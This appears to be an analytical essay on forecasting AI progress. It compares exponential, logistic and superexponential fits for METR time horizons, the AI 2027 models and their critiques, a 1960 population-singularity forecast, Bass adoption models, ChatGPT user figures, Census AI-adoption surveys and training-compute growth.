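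Farmer and Lafond's study of technologies comes closer to providing a base rate, because they made forecasts from every possible starting point instead of picking out failures. Their forecasts assumed that the average pace of improvement would continue, and they held up fairly well. This suggests that a persistent trend is a sensible default for technology. But their data are about costs, and few of the series improved nearly as fast as METR's horizons, so the comparison supports Alexander's general advice better than his 22%.

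### How soon a plateau would show

Calling a ceiling early gives less extra warning than it might seem to. In the eleven-point example, the early doubling time is 131 days. If the last point is exactly at the inflection point of a logistic curve, the exponential fitted to those points would be nearly four times too high a year later. If errors are independent, a one-year forecast can be off by a factor of 2.8, so the forecaster could detect the slowdown by then. If errors follow a random walk, the forecast can be off by a factor of 9, and the forecaster would have to wait longer.

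If horizons had passed an inflection point in June 2025, METR's readings by the middle of 2026 should have been well below the old trend, but they were above it. A forecaster who suspects a ceiling today could make the claim as easy to check by stating the ceiling's level, the range of ceilings that fit about as well, and the reading within the next year that would refute the claim.

A ceiling could also exist in some kinds of work and not in others. Naam argues that progress on real tasks is much slower than METR's chart suggests. He reports that the horizon for work inside OpenAI, at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's series implied. Four months is slightly less than one doubling time at METR's pace, so the comparison tests whether the horizon roughly doubled. If staff began to hand over harder tasks in those months, measured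 growth could have slowed even as the models improved. Growth can also fall below a forecast without approaching a limit.

Such a difference is plausible. Developers have made much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Newsroom America reports that this is harder where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. In METR's November tests, AI models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. If progress depends on a series of separate advances, the next one may have to come from outside the tasks that a computer can check. But the November tests measured these abilities at only one date, so METR would have to repeat them on later models to find out whether the abilities are rising quickly, slowly or not at all.

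## Judging a claim that growth is faster than exponential

A claim that AI progress is superexponential can rest on how well a curve fits past data, or on reasons to expect such growth that are independent of those data. At present the data provide little support. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up, but a single increase in the growth rate could explain that. The date at which Moss's fitted curve reaches infinity mostly reflects his starting assumption.

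Even the best-known supporters of superexponential growth rely mainly on theory. AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, accepts in its December 2025 *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that the recent speed-up in METR's horizons is not strong evidence. In the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo gives two reasons for caution. The speed-up also appears on other benchmarks, where the theory doesn't predict superexponential growth. Developers also began to expand reinforcement learning rapidly in 2024, and they can't keep up that pace once it uses most of their training compute. He leaned towards expecting a return to the long-run average, though he thought it plausible that horizons were starting to shoot up towards infinity.

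### A horizon with no upper limit

The main theoretical argument for faster-than-exponential growth comes from METR's original study. If an AI system can complete every task that expert humans can, with a success rate of at least 80%, then no task is too long for it and its 80% horizon is infinite. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so if such a system ever arrives, horizons must grow faster than exponentially at some point before it does. Thomas Kwa still called this a good argument in his January 2026 note for METR.

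Whether the horizon becomes infinite depends on how often the system succeeds at extremely long tasks. In METR's formula, if the steepness β is positive, the success rate falls towards zero as tasks get longer, so every horizon is finite. An infinite 80% horizon requires a curve that levels off above 80% or rises with task length. For an AI that is better than people at long tasks, AI Futures Project considers either of these substantially more likely than a curve that eventually drops below 80%.

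Part of the reason is that the group counts an AI as successful only if it works as fast as a human and uses no more than a proportionate share of computing power. The AI therefore gets more time and computing power on longer tasks. METR sets no such limits.

The group illustrates the point with human programmers sped up 100 times. In the time an ordinary programmer needs for one attempt, a sped-up one could make 100. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%, however long the task is. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the programmer recognises a success. A programmer who misunderstands the task in the same way each time gains much less from trying again.

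### Why the horizon might stay finite

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist titotal, rejects the idea of an infinite horizon because, taken literally, it would describe a task that takes a person infinitely long. The *AI 2027* group answers that the AI only has to complete every task people can finish, and each of those takes a finite time. This resolves the literal objection, but the forecast behind *AI 2027* had itself raised a harder one, which titotal quotes. METR grades AI systems on their absolute success rate, so if that rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, as it does for METR's human test-takers, the horizon stays finite.

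A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose that for each hour of human work a task contains, an AI has a small chance ε of making an error it never corrects. Its success rate on a task of t hours is (1 − ε)^t, so its 80% horizon is

h = ln 0.8 / ln(1 − ε), or about 0.22/ε.

If an AI makes one fatal error per 1,000 hours on average, its 80% horizon is about 223 hours. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so if developers halve the rate at regular intervals, horizons grow exponentially for as long as that continues. An infinite horizon would require an error rate of zero, or one that falls so quickly during a task that the total risk of a fatal error stays below 20% however long the task is. An AI that keeps checking and repairing its work might have an error rate that falls this quickly, but nobody has measured this on tasks lasting months.

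A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that an AI can be superhuman with a finite horizon. The reader argued that a software engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career programming programs for only ten years, so an AI with an 80% horizon of ten years already exceeds what one person could do. The reader compared this with chess programs, which keep improving long after beating every human but cannot solve infinitely long puzzles.

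The group replied with a model in which people and AI both achieve more as they spend longer on a task. Today AI starts ahead but people gain more from extra time, so people eventually overtake it. Once AI also gains more than people from extra time, people never catch up and the horizon is infinite. The group still accepted that it was reasonable to keep the exponential and lower the horizon required for automated coding. Someone who does this can expect very capable AI soon without expecting any curve to go to infinity.

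Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, the argument doesn't establish when growth will become noticeably faster than exponential. AI Futures Project concedes that growth might stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, but guesses that the change will appear earlier. If AI is approaching an infinite horizon, the success curves of newer models should be getting flatter. METR's cross-validation gives no clear sign of this, since a logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best.

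### Whether longer tasks need new skills

A second reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth is that very long tasks may demand few skills beyond those needed for moderately long ones. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may take a lot of specialised knowledge. AI Futures Project expects planning, dividing up the work and correcting mistakes to matter more in going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks. Long projects use these skills repeatedly, so improving them should help with tasks of many lengths.

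Eli Lifland, who led the group's modelling of time horizons, tried to quantify this. He estimated how much harder it is to go from a time horizon of one hour to four hours than from one week to four weeks, without checking what his answers would imply for the forecast. His estimate implied a doubling factor, d, of about 0.93. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied about 0.7. He expects substantial curvature to begin between weeks and months, which would be beyond nearly all of METR's measurements so far.

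titotal doubts that AI systems will find longer tasks relatively easier. Today's systems learn from huge numbers of examples, and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. An amateur might manage a week-long programming job by following tutorials, but a year-long one needs an experienced engineer.

If longer tasks need few new skills, each doubling of human time should add less difficulty for AI as tasks lengthen, which can in principle be measured. Nguyen and Fithian's curve for converting human time into difficulty does not flatten between about 30 minutes and 30 hours. This is evidence against early flattening, but the curve could still flatten for tasks that take months.

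### AI that speeds up AI research

AI could also speed up its own progress by helping researchers build better AI. Unlike the arguments about long tasks, this one applies to AI progress in general. But this feedback loop doesn't necessarily make growth superexponential, because improvements may also become harder to find.

Kwa shows how these forces compete in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Let S be the efficiency of AI software and R the research output of an AI company. In his model, the proportional growth rate of S is

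S′/S = R/S^β,

where β measures how quickly further improvements get harder. Kwa puts it between 0.3 and 1. If β is 0.5, research output must double every time efficiency quadruples just to keep the growth rate constant. Growth is superexponential only while R rises faster than S^β.

Automation raises R less than one might expect, because experiments need computing power as well as labour. If AI does 99% of research tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining 1%, which multiplies effective human labour by 100. In Kwa's parameter ranges, this increase raises research output only by a factor of about 1.6 to 5.

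In Kwa's simulations, software efficiency grows extremely fast but more slowly than exponentially, and AI automates 99% of AI research in 2032 in the median case. Growth is slower than exponential partly because Kwa leaves out research taste, the ability to choose good research directions and experiments. Still, the simulations show that AI could automate most AI research within a few years without superexponential growth in efficiency.

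The group's own model includes research taste. In its median case, better taste alone would not sustain acceleration after full automation, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, however, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

### How the curve entered *AI 2027*

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025) contains the calculations behind *AI 2027*. It forecasts when a company will develop a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding work of the company's best engineers much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extrapolates METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months.

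Lifland gave exponential and superexponential growth 45% weight each, while Nikola Jurkovic gave them 50% and 40%. Both left 10% for slower growth. On the superexponential path, each doubling took 10% less time than the last. They gave several reasons for this path, including the recent speed-up in METR's data, but no evidence that the reduction should be 10% rather than some other figure.

Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years on tasks like METR's, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. The table shows how long it takes to reach each threshold at their central settings, counting a year as 2,000 working hours and ignoring any help from AI in research.

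| Horizon required | Exponential growth | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| Infinite | Never | 3.75 years |

Lifland's higher threshold for a superhuman coder delays its forecast arrival by more than two years if growth is exponential, but by only about eight months if growth is superexponential. On the superexponential path, the definition of the milestone therefore makes little difference, and the shape of the curve matters more.

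The labels are also slightly misleading, as titotal points out. The forecast assumed that AI would speed up research on every path, so even the "exponential" path grew faster than exponentially in calendar time.

### The dispute over the model

As titotal points out, the starting horizon does not affect when the superexponential path reaches infinity. A horizon that began at one nanosecond would reach infinity on the same date as one that began at 15 minutes.

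AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the doubling time depends on the horizon already reached. The whole curve would then move to the right, and a system starting at 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling. This is a reasonable defence of the curve, but it makes the result depend even more on knowing how hard doublings are at every horizon length.

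titotal also fitted two superexponential curves to METR's points, each with three parameters. They were nearly indistinguishable over the existing data, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Even strong evidence that growth is superexponential would therefore not justify a particular date. The *AI 2027* team agreed that many different curves fit the data and stood by its decision to give superexponential growth substantial weight.

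It did accept some corrections. Its original code overstated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. With typical settings, research at the halfway point went 3.06 times as fast as without AI, instead of the 1.87 times Lifland had intended. Fixing this delayed the median arrival by about nine months. This and other corrections, including some from another critic, moved the median of Lifland's horizon forecast from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

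Another problem was that a widely shared chart showed new AI models close to a steep *AI 2027* curve that didn't come from the forecasting model. The team later found that its code had made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon, rather than of the horizon itself, 15% easier, which produces a much more extreme kind of growth. It argued that the chart had understated how far ahead of the forecast the new results were, because the forecasting model's central path rose more slowly in 2025. But the team acknowledged that the results were mainly evidence of a faster pace and only weak evidence about curvature.

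### What the doubling factor does to the dates

The group replaced its forecast with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The new model keeps the doubling factor but applies it to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. With d = 0.92, each doubling of the horizon takes 8% fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the last. Horizon growth can still slow in calendar time if effective compute grows more slowly.

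In one default version of the model, changing d from 0.92 to 1 delays the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. Superintelligence here means AI that, in virtually all mental work, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. The exact dates depend on the other settings. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the group switched the defaults from Lifland's estimates to Kokotajlo's in January 2026.

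The arrival date of an earlier milestone, an "automated coder" that can replace all of an AI company's human programmers, is just as sensitive to d. According to Kwa's January note for METR, plausible changes in d can move that date anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data to narrow the range. Kwa leaves time horizons out of his simpler model because he suspects they are too poorly defined to determine d.

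The measured pace of growth affects a forecast almost as much as the shape of the curve. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, replacing his superexponential with an exponential delays the automated coder by five years, from 2029 to 2034. If the exponential has a four-month doubling time, as horizons seemed to have since 2024, the date is 2030, only a year later than in his superexponential forecast.

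METR's series is too short to determine d, so Lifland chose his central value of 0.92 mostly by judgment. His rough guesses for very long tasks suggested 0.7, but he thought that value fitted the past data poorly and seemed too aggressive compared with other trends.

### A test by the summer of 2025

In a comment thread on *AI 2027* in spring 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that if the horizon trend was already accelerating, this would be clear by the summer and his timelines would shorten.

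Results from the summer could not have tested the forecast's superexponential path. Starting from 15 minutes in March with a doubling time of 4.5 months, the exponential path gives an 80% horizon of about 38 minutes in September. Making each doubling 10% shorter than the last raises that by less than 2%. METR's older doubling time of seven months gives 27 minutes, so the results could at most help to show which doubling time was right. With a first doubling of 131 days, a path on which each doubling takes 8% less time than the last (d = 0.92) needs about 21 months to reach twice the horizon of the exponential path (d = 1).

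The result did not clearly support acceleration. By December, the group reported that 80% horizons had grown more slowly than its earlier central settings predicted, and Kokotajlo leaned against reading the longer speed-up as superexponential. His timelines had also lengthened. When *AI 2027* came out, his median for a superhuman coder was 2028. By the end of 2025, his median for an automated coder, a less demanding milestone, was late 2029.

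### Which evidence moved the forecasts

Most of the change in the forecast in 2025 came from revising the model. With central settings, the old model's superexponential path predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model predicted one in December 2031. AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a smaller boost from AI before that milestone, and about two more to changes in how the model treats computing power and the number of researchers. New settings, mostly for the growth of time horizons, account for the remaining year. Only 0.6 years came directly from slower growth in 80% time horizons.

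AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed the direction of the forecasts, moving Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. The group now estimated that horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, compared with 5.5 to 6 months in early December. This faster pace probably explains much of the change in the forecasts. Kokotajlo had said in December that he would shorten his timelines if benchmark trends kept up their recent pace, though he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

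In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence. It had added forecasts based on companies' revenue and on uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers' work. Kokotajlo had already argued for using uplift in December, because it is closer than METR's horizons to what the model tries to predict. He also worried that METR might no longer be able to measure horizons by 2027, leaving forecasters unable to tell a steady exponential from a rise to infinity.

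None of these forecast revisions confirms superexponential growth. A forecaster who always assumed exponential growth would also have moved the date earlier after learning that horizons were doubling every four months instead of every six.

### The population singularity of 13 November 2026

An older forecast shows how a hyperbolic curve can fail after fitting well for a long time. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday* in the journal *Science*. They fitted historical estimates of world population with

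N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the calendar year. The population goes to infinity at t = 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026. Each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, so d is about 0.5. They gave the date an error range of only 5.5 years either way.

They also had a reason to expect a curve of this shape. Animals compete for limited resources, but people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming the limits on its own growth. The table compares their curve with approximate modern estimates.

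| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Yearly growth on the curve | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion | 53% | 0.9% |

The forecast of total population held up for more than three decades, with the real population slightly above the curve until the mid-1990s and below it afterwards. But the growth rate peaked in the 1960s, soon after the paper appeared, and by the mid-1970s it was below the rate implied by the curve. The total took about twenty years longer to fall below the curve because it had started above it and changes slowly.

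The hyperbola's success up to 1990 is weaker evidence for it than it seems. World population grew by about 1.9% a year in the 1950s, and exponential growth at that rate from 1960 also gives 5.3 billion for 1990. The two forecasts differed clearly only later, and by then growth was slower than either predicted.

Population growth slowed mainly because people had fewer children as child mortality fell, education spread and contraception became available. The hyperbola could not represent such a change. Its narrow error range showed only how precisely the data fixed the date of the singularity, assuming the hyperbola was right. METR's record is much shorter, so a singularity date estimated from it deserves even less confidence.

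The failure of this famous population forecast doesn't rule out superexponential growth. The growth rate of world population rose over many centuries, and a forecaster in 1700 who assumed a constant rate would have badly underestimated growth over the next 250 years. One failure also isn't enough to estimate how often such forecasts fail, and the causes of falling birth rates have no obvious counterpart in AI.

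The delay between the two warning signs suggests a better way to check a superexponential claim about AI. A forecaster can state in advance how the doubling time should change as horizons grow, as well as when horizons should reach a given level. If doublings take 131 days at a horizon of 12 hours and d is 0.92, they should take about 95 days by the time horizons reach a working month. If they still take 131 days at that point, growth has so far been exponential, even if the horizon is close to the predicted curve.

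## Reading adoption and computing-power data

World population stopped growing hyperbolically when the causes of its growth changed. AI adoption has to slow for the simpler reason that there are only so many people and firms. Some kind of S-shape is therefore certain, but a short series gives poor estimates of how far below 100% the share of users will level off, and when.

### The Bass model

Marketing researchers often describe adoption with a model that Frank Bass proposed in 1969. It assumes that people take up a new product either because of outside influence, such as advertising, or because they imitate those who already have it. As Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn explain in a technical note, the model concerns the rate at which people who haven't yet adopted do so. That rate is p + qN/m, where N is the number of adopters so far, m is the ceiling, p is the strength of outside influence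 and q is the strength of imitation. Since m − N people have yet to adopt,

dN/dt = (p + qN/m)(m − N).

If p is zero, this is the logistic equation with growth rate q and ceiling m. A positive p lets growth start with no adopters, when there is nobody to imitate. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.4 per year, new adoptions peak after nine years, when just under half of the eventual users have adopted.

Before that peak, m and q are hard to tell apart. Suppose 20% of firms use a product, the number of users is growing by 20% a year, and outside influence is negligible. A ceiling of m = 100% with q = 0.25 and a ceiling of m = 25% with q = 1 both give that growth rate. In the second case, imitation is stronger, but adoption is already close to its ceiling.

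In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) found that published estimates of the adoption ceiling were often close to the number of adopters in the last period observed. They also refitted the Bass model to twelve innovations as more data came in. Each 10% rise in the number of adopters went with a rise of roughly 5% in the estimated ceiling and a fall of 10% in q, the model's imitation parameter.

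The same drift appeared in simulated data that followed the Bass model exactly apart from noise, so it can arise even when a product finds no new markets. In realistic conditions, the fitted ceiling could be 20% too low and the fitted q 30% too high. The bias depended on the noise, the number of points and how far adoption still was from its true ceiling. More flexible models made the drift worse in the six cases that Van den Bulte and Lilien tested, because these models had more parameters to fit to the same few points.

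But a forecaster can't just add a fifth to every estimated ceiling. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the estimates can drift in opposite directions depending on whether the adoption curve is skewed towards early or late adopters. A forecaster can't tell from early data which way the curve will be skewed.

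### ChatGPT's vanishing ceiling

ChatGPT's weekly user count is a good test case. OpenAI announces it from time to time, and *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, collects the announcements. The doubling times below are approximate because the figures are round and most are dated only by month.

| Period | Weekly users, millions | Doubling time |
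|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to August 2024 | 100 to 200 | 9 months |
| August 2024 to March 2025 | 200 to 500 | 5 months |
| March to October 2025 | 500 to 800 | 9 months |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 800 to 900 | 24 months |
| February to September 2026 | 900 to 1,200 | 17 months |

In February 2026, growth appeared to be running out. Three equally spaced readings y₀, y₁ and y₂ are enough to calculate the ceiling of a logistic curve:

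K = [2y₀y₁y₂ − y₁²(y₀ + y₂)] / (y₀y₂ − y₁²).

The figures for December 2024, July 2025 and February 2026, which are seven months apart, are 300, 700 and 900 million. A logistic curve through them has a ceiling of 955 million, 6% above the latest figure. The February figure was reported as "more than 900 million", and if it was actually 950 million, the ceiling would be 1,041 million. Both estimates are slightly above the last data point, as in the studies that Van den Bulte and Lilien examined.

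The logistic curve predicted 945 million users seven months later, but OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion. Even raising the ceiling to allow for a 20% bias would have given only 1.19 billion. Growth had sped up slightly, so no logistic curve fits the readings for July 2025, February 2026 and September 2026, and the formula gives a negative ceiling.

The series does rule out continued growth at the 2025 pace and, even more clearly, a superexponential curve that started from that pace. If users had kept doubling every nine months after October 2025, there would have been about 1.9 billion by September 2026, and the gap between that and the reported figure is too large for rounding to explain. Over the year to September 2026, the doubling time was about 20 months.

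Doubling time can lengthen even when no ceiling is near. A straight line that adds 39 million users a month from March 2025 comes within about a sixth of every figure announced since then, and linear growth has no ceiling. A logistic curve with a ceiling of several billion users is also compatible with the slowdown. The only firm limit is world population. At one doubling every 20 months, everyone on Earth would be using ChatGPT weekly by the spring of 2031, so even this slower exponential has to end before then.

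The readings need care because a company chooses when to announce a milestone and is unlikely to publicise a fall. The Information reported on 28 July 2026 that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users, seven months after OpenAI's target date for reaching that number. Three days later, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported a figure that could include other products or cover a period longer than a week. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reported that ChatGPT itself passed a billion weekly users in August and 1.2 billion in late September. In December OpenAI still said "over 1.2 billion", according to IT之家. Growth may have slowed again in the autumn, or OpenAI may have been waiting for a rounder number.

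### One survey, three questions

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is a better instrument. It goes to about 200,000 American businesses every two weeks, and about 20,000 answered each time in late 2025. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 3.7% said in September 2023 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". Two years later the share was about 10%.

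In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, such as marketing or accounting. The first result was 17.3%. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by Kent Applied, a consultancy that tabulates the survey, shows the share reaching 24.6% by early October 2026. The table shows how ignoring the change of question affects a forecaster's doubling time.

| Readings | Period | Doubling time |
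|---|---|---|
| Old question, 3.7% to 10% | September 2023 to September 2025 | 17 months |
| Broader question, 17.3% to 24.6% | November 2025 to October 2026 | 21 months |
| Both joined together, 3.7% to 24.6% | September 2023 to October 2026 | 13 months |

The new wording makes the joined series grow faster than either of its parts. It also creates an apparent burst in late 2025, when recorded use rose by 73% in about two months.

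One remedy is to fit a single growth rate while letting the level jump when the question changes:

ln y = a + bt + cS,

where S is 0 before November 2025 and 1 afterwards. The coefficient c absorbs the jump, so only growth within each question affects b. Multiplying all the older readings by 1.73 has the same effect on the slope, but it also claims to say how many firms would have answered yes to the broader question in 2023, and that is doubtful. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, found that the jump ranged from 47% in professional services to 159% in manufacturing. The right multiplier therefore depends on which industries have adopted AI, and that changes over time. A shutdown of the federal government also stopped the survey for six weeks just before the change, so the two series don't overlap.

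Shortly before the question changed, several people thought that adoption had peaked. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a chart from the investment firm Apollo that showed AI use among firms with at least 250 employees falling from about 14% in July 2025 to 12% in August. In November, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* described business adoption as flatlining and estimated that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11%.

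By October 2026, about 40% of the large firms said yes to the broader question, up from about 30% in February. The wording was the same both times, so the rise is evidence against a general plateau. The earlier reading could still be right about the narrower use, because firms may have stopped finding new ways to use AI in production while continuing to adopt it in their offices.

The dip may also have come from a change in the survey sample. According to the *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Census Bureau replaces its whole sample every year, and it did so in mid-July 2025, just as the large firms' share began to fall. The published standard errors cover chance differences between samples but not systematic ones, such as a change in which firms reply.

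### Flat for six months, then rising

Data from the broader question have also shown a false plateau. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) described use as hovering between 17% and 20% in surveys from December 2025 to early May 2026, with no significant change among firms with fewer than 20 employees. The national figure once fell by 1.4 percentage points in two weeks.

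Each business answers once every twelve weeks, so an average of six surveys covers the whole sample and removes differences between the groups. The four such averages from November 2025 to early October 2026 are 17.9%, 18.9%, 20.8% and 23.3%. They rise by 1.0, 1.9 and 2.5 points, so the early stretch that looked flat was the slow beginning of an acceleration.

How much do these readings reveal about the ceiling? The table extends four curves that all pass through the first and last averages.

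| Assumed ceiling | Share of firms in August 2027 | Share of firms in August 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 30% |
| 50% | 31% | 43% |
| 100% | 33% | 56% |
| None (exponential) | 34% | 73% |

All four curves run above the two middle averages, the 30% curve by about 0.9 points and the others by about 0.6 or 0.7. Sampling error in a twelve-week average is probably between 0.1 and 0.2 points, so none of the curves fits well. The data bend upwards more than any of them, which counts most against the low ceiling. But the last average comes entirely from a new sample, which the bureau introduced at the end of July 2026. The share rose by only 0.3 points at the changeover and by another 2.8 in the next ten weeks, so the new sample is unlikely to explain the whole acceleration.

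For forecasts of a few months, asking firms about their plans may work better than fitting any curve. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that around the turn of the year, firms' answers implied that 22% would be using AI within six months. The actual share in late July was 21.8%. Allen found that plans were also about right for the first half of 2025. However, plans are less useful for longer forecasts, because a firm that hasn't yet thought about AI can't report a plan to use it in 2029.

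In October 2026 the survey's wording changed again. A presidential order had told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note on the former name. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "yes" fell from 24.6% to 24.2% and "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share saying yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. Whether adoption fell or rose in those two weeks therefore depends on whether one counts the firms that didn't know. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers, but a forecaster should treat October 2026 as another break in the series.

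### Firms, workers and hours

AI adoption can look early or late on its S-curve, depending on the unit counted. Allen compares three American surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI in some form.

Part of the gap between the first figure and the last arises because large firms adopt AI more often and employ more people. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that weighting the Census survey's answers by employment raises its 18% only to 32%. Allen suggests that some of the rest may come from how the surveys word their questions and whom they ask. A series at 78% can't double again, so its growth rate has to fall soon, while the share of firms, at 18%, can still double twice. Plotting only one of these series could therefore make AI adoption look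 nearly complete or just begun, without showing whether the use of AI at work was slowing.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to inferring rapid diffusion from such adoption figures. They discuss an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, which had spread faster than the personal computer. However, most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and a computer cost much more to try than a chatbot does. They argue that AI's effects will arrive over decades because people and organisations change their habits slowly.

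Their point about intensity holds up well. In Allen's figures for November 2025, only 12% of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week, less than a third of all those who used it for work. But daily use had risen by 32% in a year, almost exactly as fast as use of any kind. Low daily use is a reason to expect growth to continue for a long time, but it is little guide to how fast that growth will be. Hours of use would be better data for this argument, but few surveys have tracked them for long.

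### The shrinking slope of training compute

Unlike adoption, training compute has no natural ceiling at 100%, and its record is longer, but estimates of its growth have still changed a great deal. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than elevenfold growth a year. Epoch AI now estimates that compute for frontier models grows roughly fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. Over six years, growth at the first rate would lead to about 150 times as much compute as growth at the second.

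OpenAI's slope depended heavily on where its line ended. Training compute rose about 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from late 2017. That is 18 doublings in five years, or one every 3.3 months, so these two systems alone nearly reproduce the trend. AlphaGo Zero was exceptional because it learned from millions of games against itself. If the trend had continued, the record in mid-2020 would have been more than 500 times AlphaGo Zero's compute. GPT-3, released then, used only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero by OpenAI's own estimates. Ending the line at GPT-3 lengthens the doubling time to 4.8 months.

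In 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, several of whom went on to found Epoch AI, collected estimates of the training compute used for more than a hundred models. They found that compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, but about every ten months for the very largest models since late 2015. Their disagreement with OpenAI was therefore partly about which models to include in the trend. A line fitted to all notable models describes the whole field, while a line fitted only to the record-setting models depends on a handful of systems and reflects what the richest developers can afford.

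Missing estimates are a growing problem for this series. The developers of the leading closed models don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to infer it from hardware, spending or performance. For many of the 2026 models, they have too little information to make an estimate, and those estimates are needed to tell whether the pace has changed.

Suppose a new record came every six months for five years, with compute growing fivefold a year for the first four years and twofold in the fifth. A straight line fitted to all eleven records on a log scale gives growth of about 4.4-fold a year, which hides most of the slowdown. If the last two records are missing, the line gives exactly fivefold and the slowdown disappears, as would a speed-up in the final year. Inferring the missing values from performance could make this worse, because estimates based on the usual relation between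 compute and ability will tend to put new models back on the old line.

What a series measures can also change, as it did in the Census survey. Developers now use more of their computing power for reinforcement learning and for generating training data. An estimate that covers only the first phase of training will show a slowdown when developers have merely moved computing power to these other uses.

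### Limits that the series cannot show

Steady exponential growth gives no indication of when it will end, but training runs use money, electricity and chips, and people can estimate how much of each will be available. If chips deliver 40% more computing per dollar and per watt each year, fivefold annual growth in compute requires 3.6 times as much money and power each year, unless the runs also last longer. The next table starts from an illustrative run that costs $1 billion and draws 0.2 gigawatts.

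| Years from now | Cost of the run | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 0.2 GW |
| 2 | $13 billion | 2.6 GW |
| 4 | $160 billion | 33 GW |
| 6 | $2.1 trillion | 415 GW |

The figure in the last row is nearly as much electricity as the United States uses on average. So on these assumptions the present pace can't continue for six years, although no one could tell that from the past data.

Even a rough estimate of the ceiling is useful here because growth is so fast. If the largest feasible training run draws between 5 and 50 gigawatts, the ceiling is uncertain by a factor of ten, but the time to reach it ranges only from 2.5 to 4.3 years. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, some 10,000 times GPT-4's, would be possible by 2030, with power as the tightest limit. At fivefold growth a year from GPT-4's release, the largest run would reach that size around the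 end of 2028. Growth would then have to slow unless developers found more power than Epoch AI expected. Early adoption data, by contrast, give a fair idea of the current pace but almost none of the ceiling.

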